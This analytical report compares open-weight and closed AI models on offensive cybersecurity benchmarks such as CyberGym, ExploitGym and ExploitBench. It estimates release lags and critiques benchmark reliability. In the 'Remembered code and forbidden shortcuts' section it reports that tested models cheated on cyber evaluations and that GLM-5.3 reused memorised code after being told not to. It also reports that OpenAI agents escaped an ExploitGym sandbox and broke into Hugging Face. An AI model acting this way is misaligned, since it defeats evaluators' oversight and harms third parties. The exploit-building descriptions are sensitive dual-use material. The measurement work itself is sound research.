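The 76% figure is from the charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI give no lag in months for Kimi K3. They compare it with a weaker open-weight model and with an average of much stronger closed ones, so they have no closed model of similar strength to count the lag from. GLM-5.2 provides a rough upper limit, because it matched a closed model from February on CAISI's scale and Kimi K3 beat it. If Moonshot published the weights on schedule at the end of July, Kimi K3 was probably less than six months behind closed models at that point. This estimate has a wide margin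 of error because CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its scale using ExploitBench alone.

Small differences between reports deserve little attention. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month, with no explanation for the difference.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic researchers. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

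### A lag in hours of human work

Lyptus Research applies METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes an earlier study in which he applied the method to cybersecurity using five benchmarks. He found that the best models of June 2025 had a time horizon of six minutes.

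The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus based its study on 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached a horizon of roughly three hours. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also 5.7 months behind. Clark's *Import AI 452* identifies the model behind that figure as GLM-5, a predecessor of the two Z.ai models that CAISI assessed.

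The lag and the doubling time being equal has a simple meaning if Lyptus read the lag from its trend line. On a trend that doubles at a steady rate,

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed horizon / open-weight horizon)

An open-weight model that lags by one doubling time can handle tasks half as long as the trend for closed models predicts for that date.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the token limit. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the limit was ten million tokens instead of two million. By the same formula, that is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the trend's pace, which is nearly twice the lag. The lag stays the same if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens. But if they tend to get stuck, as GLM-5.2 did on AISI's range, a test with a low limit understates their lag on long tasks. AISI's run with 50 million tokens per task suggests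 that this isn't a serious problem for narrow tasks.

### Why GLM-5.3 can be four or six to seven months behind

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI applies a modified version of the general index's method to about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that result on 16 October, a month after CAISI's assessment.

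| Body | Date | Open-weight model | Test | Closed comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025, internal | Several, January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | Closed frontier | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months, from release dates |
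| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Scale from four benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI / CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, The Last Ones | Average of strongest US models | None given |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
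| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 | GLM-5 | Time horizon, 291 tasks | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |

Most of the 2026 rows are for Z.ai models. When AISI tested Z.ai and DeepSeek side by side, DeepSeek's model had the longer lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash don't appear to have an official cyber estimate yet.

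CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by four months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven could both follow from the same score. Suppose GLM-5.3 scores higher than Opus 4.6, from February, and lower than Mythos Preview, from April. An analyst who measures from the frontier model it has caught up with, Opus 4.6, gets a lag of six to seven months to the end of August, when the weights were due. Another analyst may measure from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, as the formula for release lag does. That model is Mythos Preview, which gives a lag of between four and five months.

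The end date could also explain the difference. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Counting to the announcement rather than the release of the weights shortens the lag by half a month. If Epoch AI's figure is a current lag, it runs to October instead, and six to seven months before 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, close to the release of Mythos Preview. Both bodies would then place GLM-5.3 at roughly the level of April's closed models, and the extra two months would be the time since August.

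Mythos Preview is an awkward starting point for measuring the lag because, as Fasano and colleagues explain, Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. GPT-5.5 came out publicly the same month, but it scored 16 points lower on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. On a test like that, an analyst who counted only publicly available models might have to start from a later one and would get a shorter lag.

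The choice of tests also matters more for GLM-5.3 than for most models. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the gains came from later training. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the gains were largest in exploitation, where the model's scores more than doubled. Anthropic's tests measured exploit building, and on that skill alone GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. GLM-5.3 built complete ExploitBench exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

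Other tests suggest a longer lag. The security firm Irregular likened its results to a progression in closed models that began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But the Cyber ECI also leans heavily towards exploit building, so the mix of tests may explain less of the gap between Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates than the dates do. Either way, the rise in the estimated lag from four months in September to six or seven in October is not evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

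It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on cyber tasks than in general. On CAISI's scales, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, but about four months behind on cyber. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, and AISI later found it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. Those results suggest that open-weight models were closer to the frontier on cyber than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, with a general lag of four months in May and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. The two Epoch AI estimates cover different models and dates, so CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 on two scales is better evidence, though it covers only one model.

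### What the April jump does to an average

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an analysis of whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation. On the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The trend before April had been fairly steady. In its time-horizon work, AISI reports that the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

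A jump of this size can lengthen the lag even if open-weight models keep improving at the same rate. In an invented example, closed and open-weight models both gain one point a month, with open-weight models five months behind. In month 10, a new closed model raises the frontier from 10 points to 17. Open-weight models still gain one point a month, so they reach 10 points in month 15, five months after closed models did. They reach 17 points in month 22, twelve months after closed models did.

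For five months after the jump, every new open-weight model in this example still has a release lag of five months, because it matches a level from before the jump. The score gap, however, has more than doubled, from five points to twelve. After month 15, the lag grows by a month every month until it reaches twelve months, although open-weight developers haven't slowed down. The average release lag is five months if measured up to month 15 and longer if measured up to month 22, so the result depends largely on when the analyst stops counting.

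The four-month lag AISI reported for GLM-5.2 belongs to the early part of this pattern. In June the model matched closed models from February, so the April jump could not affect its lag. AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

Using a trend line doesn't avoid the difficulty. CAISI draws a straight line through the closed frontier models since o1. A line that includes the April models tends to run above the level closed models had reached in February, so an open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 looks further behind than it would in a direct comparison with Opus 4.6. Without the April models, the line no longer describes the current frontier.

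Open-weight developers seem to have improved faster than the example assumes, at least in exploit building. In July, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, whose weights were due about a month after Kimi K3's, built complete exploits in 12% of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If those runs are representative, open-weight models matched most of the April gain on this benchmark in under five months. By then closed models had improved again. The strongest US models in the joint tests achieved arbitrary code execution on nearly half of the flaws, although that result may not be comparable with Anthropic's figures because the set-ups differed.

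## What cyber scores and other surrogate benchmarks can show

In August 2026, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on one cyber benchmark and far lower on two others. Baptista and Chen explained for Reuters that Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and that Anthropic supplies it only to vetted organisations. All three tests are surrogate benchmarks, which stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly, in this case success in real cyberattacks. Every estimate of how many months open-weight models lag in cyber ability depends on such tests, and whether they lag at all can depend on which test is used.

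These are the cyber scores in Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, with ExploitGym counted in tasks solved:

| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
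| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |

The scores in the second row are probably Mythos 5's, although Z.ai's page labels them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which would mean the public model that passes risky requests to Opus 4.8. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) and Reuters both attribute them to Mythos 5, and a model that passed its exploit work to Opus 4.8 would score about 40% on ExploitBench.

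### From a bug report to a working attack

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws are memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, that Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz found and developers later fixed. In the standard setting, the model gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, with its type, cause and rough location. To pass, it has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. A human expert needs about five hours for this kind of work.

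CyberGym's standard setting gives the model a description of a known flaw, although Z.ai describes the benchmark as a test of vulnerability discovery. A harder setting omits the description.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops, giving the model the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw. The model must write an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, and prove it worked by reading a secret string that is otherwise out of reach. An AI judge checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve Chrome's V8 engine and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

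CyberGym tests nothing after the crash, and turning a crash into a usable attack takes a lot of work. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line script that crashed a debugging build of the engine but produced only a harmless error on the normal build. The model found that the flaw depended on the type of object in the script, and used a different object to read memory beyond its limits. It then found where the program kept its data, built fake objects that let it read any address, and redirected a function call to the program that prints the secret string.

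The models differ most in this later work. With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model in the study solved more than 15, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 solved four. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the same skill in Mythos Preview, its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

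The choice of test changes the lag as well as the ranking. On CyberGym, no closed model in Z.ai's table scored as high as GLM-5.3, so there is no lag to measure, and that test alone would suggest that open-weight models had caught up. On two tests of exploit building, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the lag is again between four and five months. GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, fewer than GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, both of which date from April. On ExploitBench, it scored slightly below Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. The ExploitGym comparison is rough, since Z.ai ran only 869 of the tasks and used its own rule for counting time.

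### Why a lead of 0.7 points means little

When Wang, Shi and colleagues published CyberGym in 2025, the best models solved about 20% of its tasks. All six models in the table now score between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by about ten tasks out of 1,507.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3 on the full CyberGym set and got 85.3%. Reuters had noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results, and this run supports Z.ai's figure for its own model. However, two runs of GLM-5.3 differ by 0.8 points, more than the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, so the lead is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

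The benchmark also contains errors. Ding and Wu checked all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). In some, the official fix is incomplete, so an input that triggers the right flaw can crash both the unfixed and fixed versions and be marked as a failure. In others, the description points to a different flaw than the original crash report does. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the tasks without such problems, but about 64% of those where the description and the fix both pointed to the wrong flaw.

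A model can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. In a task on HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, GLM-5.3 was supposed to trigger an error in one part of the font-reading code but crashed a different part. The input still passed because the newer version of HarfBuzz happened to include an unrelated fix for that part. Ding and Wu found 89 passes of this kind and ten more with too little evidence to judge. Without these 99 passes, the score drops to 78.8%. Most of the judgements come from automatic matching of crash reports or from an AI model, and nobody has validated them independently. Ding and Wu tested only GLM-5.3, so Mythos 5 might lose as many points or more. But the 6.6-point correction is nine times the lead that Z.ai reported.

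CyberGym scores are now so close to the maximum that a stronger model can improve only on the few remaining tasks, some of which may be faulty. A lag measured on CyberGym today is therefore probably shorter than the real lag.

### What outside testers found

Irregular tests models on multi-stage attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 showed technical skill similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to finish the attack. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests. Help Net Security reports that in these three scenarios it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services,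 worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times. The tests weren't identical, so 23% and 90% are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that the choice of scenarios probably explains only part of it. Irregular uses its own scenarios, which makes it harder for developers to train for them and also harder for outsiders to check the results. The firm also has a commercial interest in alarming results because it works on AI security.

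The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's September test, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. With 410 attempts per model, chance could easily produce that difference. The result is compatible with the wide gap in Z.ai's table, because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with April's Mythos Preview and Z.ai compared it with the later Mythos 5.

Anthropic and Z.ai both gain from a high score for GLM-5.3, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted. Z.ai has a reason to present its model as strong. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and now gives safety as its main worry about open weights, so it has a reason to present the model as dangerous.

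Vals AI, a model evaluation company, built two simulated company networks. In the first, the model had to break into a corporate network through a public website. In the second, it had to compromise one company to reach another's systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing WIRED. On the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. The gap was 19 percentage points there but eight overall, so the two models must have scored about the same on the easier network, or DeepSeek's scored higher. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's. Two networks are too few to predict how either model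 would do on others.

Open-weight models led a November test by A Security, an Israeli firm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran every model three times inside its own four-agent attack software. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, a difference of one flaw in 14. The closed models tested came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. A Security sells the attack software, so it has an interest in showing that it works well with cheap models.

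Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested a simpler skill in the summer. Its benchmark covers one common mistake, in which a web application fails to check whether a user may open the record they asked for. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

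SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a bare prompt, while Opus 4.6 scored 37% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one dataset and one kind of flaw. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison also said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits.

In August the same model did much worse. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* scores GLM-5.2 at 26.8%, against 36.4% for Opus 4.7 and 65.6% for the new Opus 5. GLM-5.2's precision was 82.6% and its recall 16.0%, so most of the flaws it reported were real, but it missed about five in six. Its published weights don't change, so the 12-point drop must come from the test set-up or from chance. That drop is much larger than the two-point lead that had impressed people earlier in the summer.

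### What else can move a score

#### Software, time and tokens

Semgrep also ran models inside software that lists the parts of an application worth checking and directs the model to them. GPT-5.5 scored 61% this way and Opus 4.8 scored 53%, well above any result with a bare prompt or Claude Code in the same round. Dennison said that the largest differences in Semgrep's tests came from this software, not the choice of model. Semgrep builds such software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but software differences also complicate comparisons in other companies' tests. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* compared GPT-5.3-Codex, run in OpenAI's Codex program with web search, with two earlier models run in Irregular's own agent. A difference between those results could come from the models or from the programs around them.

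A time limit has a similar effect because some models write faster than others. Z.ai converted tokens into hours on ExploitGym at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Not counting the time tools take to run, GLM-5.3 can write about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 about 290,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, and Kimi K3 solved 36. Kimi K3 had solved 70 after six hours, which is enough time for it to write roughly as much as GLM-5.3 does in two, so speed accounts for nearly half of the two-hour gap.

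Longer runs can also favour the strongest models. With six hours instead of two, GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 solved 66 more. In the original ExploitGym study, Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and then no more, while Mythos Preview was still solving new ones after several hours. A two-hour test would therefore understate the difference between such models for an attacker who runs them for longer.

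#### Refusals

Safety filters can move a closed model from near the top of a ranking to the bottom. GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks in a programme that gives approved researchers access without the filters. When OpenAI's default filters were on, they blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model took any action, and the remaining attempts got no further than initial exploration.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7. The model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI still placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, but it did so without complete results for at least Opus 4.7.

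Fable 5's safeguards can distort its scores even on ordinary science tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Scores with the safeguards on measure what the public can do with the model, but a lag estimate needs the closed model's scores without them, which measure what the developer has built. Otherwise, refusals will look like a lack of skill and make the open-weight model appear closer to the closed one than it is.

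#### Remembered code and forbidden shortcuts

Some correct answers may come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and see what changed. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In a separate test, they told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the effect on the measured lag is unclear. Remembered code would make the lag look too short only if open-weight models relied on it more than closed models did.

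CyberGym uses public flaws with public fixes, and a developer may easily have trained on both. In Ding and Wu's run, GLM-5.3 passed 92% of the 139 newest tasks and 85% of the older ones, whereas a model that mostly remembered old fixes would be expected to do better on the older tasks. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because even the newest flaws date from April 2025 or earlier, more than a year before the model came out.

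Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

An unplanned route can also be a sign of skill. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview reached the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but in many of these they used a flaw other than the intended one. After the judge removed those cases, the scores were 157 and 120. GPT-5.5 is 7% behind on the first count and 24% behind on the second. The second count is better for comparing models on the same problem, but the first is closer to what matters in practice because an attacker wouldn't mind which flaw worked.

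#### Defences

The standard ExploitGym scores come from tests on programs with some of their usual protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 and GPT-5.4 on three of its 54. The other models, including GLM-5.1, succeeded on none. GPT-5.4 solved about a third as many tasks as Mythos Preview without the protections and a fifteenth as many with them. If the protections reduce later open-weight models' success as sharply, scores from unprotected programs would make those models look closer to the frontier than they would be against real software.

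These protections are fixed features of the software, and simulated networks usually have nobody to investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. A Security's test went a little further by including firewalls and limits on how fast a model could send requests.

Results from real systems avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in live networks of governments, banks, airlines and other organisations. The win shows that these models are useful outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how much they contributed compared with Tenzai's staff and software, or how the company would have done with a closed model. Similarly, Z.ai's public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects doesn't include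 the false alarms or the human work behind the count. Epoch AI's October experiment with GLM-5.3 and real browser fixes is closer to an attacker's work than most benchmarks.

### Whether one field can stand for another

Even a valid estimate of the cyber lag may not apply to other capabilities. In September, Epoch AI published a test of how well models reason about assembling IKEA furniture, using 60 photos from three builds. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months, almost the same as the institute's cyber lag of six to seven months.

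A cyber test can substitute for a furniture-assembly test only if models that improve on cyber tasks improve by a similar amount at following furniture assembly. Similar lags on the two tests don't establish this, and GLM-5.3 suggests it may not be true. The later training that made it so much better at exploitation would not obviously help a model follow furniture assembly.

The furniture test may be a fairer comparison than popular benchmarks because developers have little commercial reason to train for it. It shows a lag of seven months, which is longer than the four to six found on public benchmarks and a little shorter than the eight to ten on private ones. The test uses only sixty photos, too few to measure the lag precisely.

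There is even less evidence about biology. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, and the model refused none of the biology tasks that could be used for harm. But a biology benchmark measures harm less directly than a cyber range does. On a cyber range, the model itself attacks simulated machines, while a person who gets good answers about biology still has to do the laboratory work.

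AISI cautioned against applying its cyber estimate to other fields, where the lag can differ. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a lag of about six months overall but about four on cyber.

### What a better surrogate would need

A better cyber surrogate would cover more of an attack than CyberGym or ExploitGym does alone. Epoch AI notes that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it, and that its own cyber index mostly measures exploit building. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests more of the search for weaknesses. In its 920 tasks, the model has to find a flaw in a real project, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. The typical project has more than 600,000 lines. But the attack ends with the triggering input, so a tester would need to add exploit building and movement through a network.

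The tasks would also need to be new and hard. A generator like A Security's can produce applications that no model has seen, and including more than 14 flaws per application would leave room for a gap between the best and second-best models' scores. Testers could run every model both at equal cost and at equal numbers of tokens, with protections on, and test closed models with and without their safety filters. Each of these choices has changed a ranking or a gap in the tests above, and one headline score can't show which choices mattered.

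The hardest requirement is evidence that the score predicts something outside the test. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the CyberGym score rose by seven points, the ExploitBench score by 30 points, and the two-hour ExploitGym result from 29 tasks to 105, while Irregular's count of completed multi-stage attacks went from zero to three. Scores on the two exploit tests reflected this improvement much more clearly than CyberGym scores did, which is a reason to prefer those tests for measuring the lag. But this is only one pair of models from one developer. A proper check would rank a dozen models from several developers by benchmark score, then have the same team use each one on live networks whose owners had agreed to it.

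## The record of leaders and what removing one would change

Since July 2024, seven developers have held the best open-weight score on a general index, and the lead has changed 11 times. The record for cyber tests starts only in April 2026, and three developers have already led. Removing one developer from these records usually lengthens the lag by zero to four months, depending on the date and on how close the runner-up was. None of the sources publishes the tenures, lags after a removal or replacement times below, which are original calculations from published scores and release dates.

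### Who held the lead

In the table below, a developer takes the lead on the day it publishes an open-weight model that scores higher than every earlier one. No single index covers the whole period. The rows from July 2024 to April 2026 use the ECI, in the editions that Epoch AI published in October 2025 ("ECI 2025") and May 2026 ("ECI 2026"). Scores from the two editions are not comparable. The June 2026 row comes from Bulatov's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For the latest months, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured release lags on the same firm's Progress Index.

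| Lead from | Developer and model | Score | Release lag, days | Lead kept, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Meta, Llama 2 70B | – | – | About 5 months |
| December 2023 | Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B | – | – | Up to 5 months |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 | – | About 14 months | Up to 2 months |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1, ECI 2025 | 71 | 118 |
| 18 November 2024 | Mistral, Mistral Large 2 (update) | 128.5, ECI 2025 | 151 | 38 |
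| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | 132.3, ECI 2025 | 105 | 211 |
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | 145.8, ECI 2026 | 100 | 129 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5, ECI 2026 | 229 | 57 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | 148.2, ECI 2026 | 173 | 70 |
| 7 April 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9, ECI 2026 | 243 | 13 |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6, ECI 2026 | 153 | 57 |
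| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 51, Intelligence Index | 103 | 41 |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | –, Progress Index | 95 | Up to 85 |
| By 20 October 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | First, Intelligence Index | – | At least 15 |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337, Progress Index | 64 | 29 by 3 December |

The first three rows are approximate. Cloutier and colleagues describe Llama 2 70B as the first open model to approach the frontier and Mixtral 8x7B as the next step towards GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 then reached GPT-4's level, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, may have led for a few weeks before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

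The release date for Kimi K3's weights is partly an inference. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July, and Willison recorded its promise to publish the weights "by July 27, 2026". Raschka gives a lag of 95 days, which is exactly the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July, so Moonshot seems to have kept to its schedule. Raschka dates the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to 4 November.

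DeepSeek has led for longer than anyone else since July 2024, with 268 days in two spells, all before 27 January 2026. In the 310 days from then to 3 December 2026, Moonshot led for at least half the time, and DeepSeek did not lead at all on these indices. The lead also began to change hands faster, with the four spells before December 2025 lasting 124 days on average and the five from then to late July 2026 averaging 48.

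Many of these leads are too small to mean much. Mistral's update beat Llama 3.1 405B by less than half a point, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3-235B by 0.7 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking missed the lead by 0.2 points in November 2025. By comparison, Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central scores of both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Slightly different test results would remove some short spells in the lead and create others.

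Which model ranks as the leader also depends on the index. In the last third of April 2026, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all published large models. Artificial Analysis had Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied for first. On the later version of the index that Bulatov used, DeepSeek V4 Pro took the lead instead, which would give DeepSeek a fourth spell in the table and cut Kimi K2.6's lead to four days. In the discussion under *how far behind are open models*, which dates progress on 17 benchmarks, a contributor writes that V4 had shortened the gap less than expected, though missing scores might change that.

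### The shorter record in cybersecurity

Before 2026, the public evidence doesn't identify a leader in cybersecurity. AISI's internal tests in 2025 covered several open-weight models, and the institute published only the range of their lags. Since April, its tests, CAISI's and Epoch AI's allow a rough sequence:

| Lead from | Model | Basis for the lead | Lead kept, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's candidate for strongest at release | 53 |
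| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | AISI's and CAISI's tests | 41 |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Joint UK–US test | About 32 |
| About 28 August 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | At least 49 |

The evidence for the first row is the weakest, because AISI didn't compare V4-Pro with Kimi K2.6 or MiMo V2.5 Pro. The second row is also uncertain, because CAISI judged only that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. The last lead runs to 16 October, when Barry still ranked GLM-5.3 first on the Cyber ECI. It may have lasted longer, since nobody has published an official cyber estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

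Z.ai led for at least 90 of these 175 days. On the general record it led for only 54 days, in two spells, so it seems much more important as a publisher of cyber-attack ability than of general AI ability. This makes it the obvious first developer to remove from the record when testing whether a single developer sets the pace of open-weight cyber ability.

### Deleting Z.ai from the cyber record

On 17 July 2026, when CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out, the model was about as good on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. Without Z.ai, the best open-weight model AISI had tested would have been DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025.

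current lag with Z.ai = 17 July − 5 February = 162 days

current lag without Z.ai = 17 July − 24 November = 235 days

Deleting Z.ai therefore lengthens the lag by 73 days, or about two and a half months.

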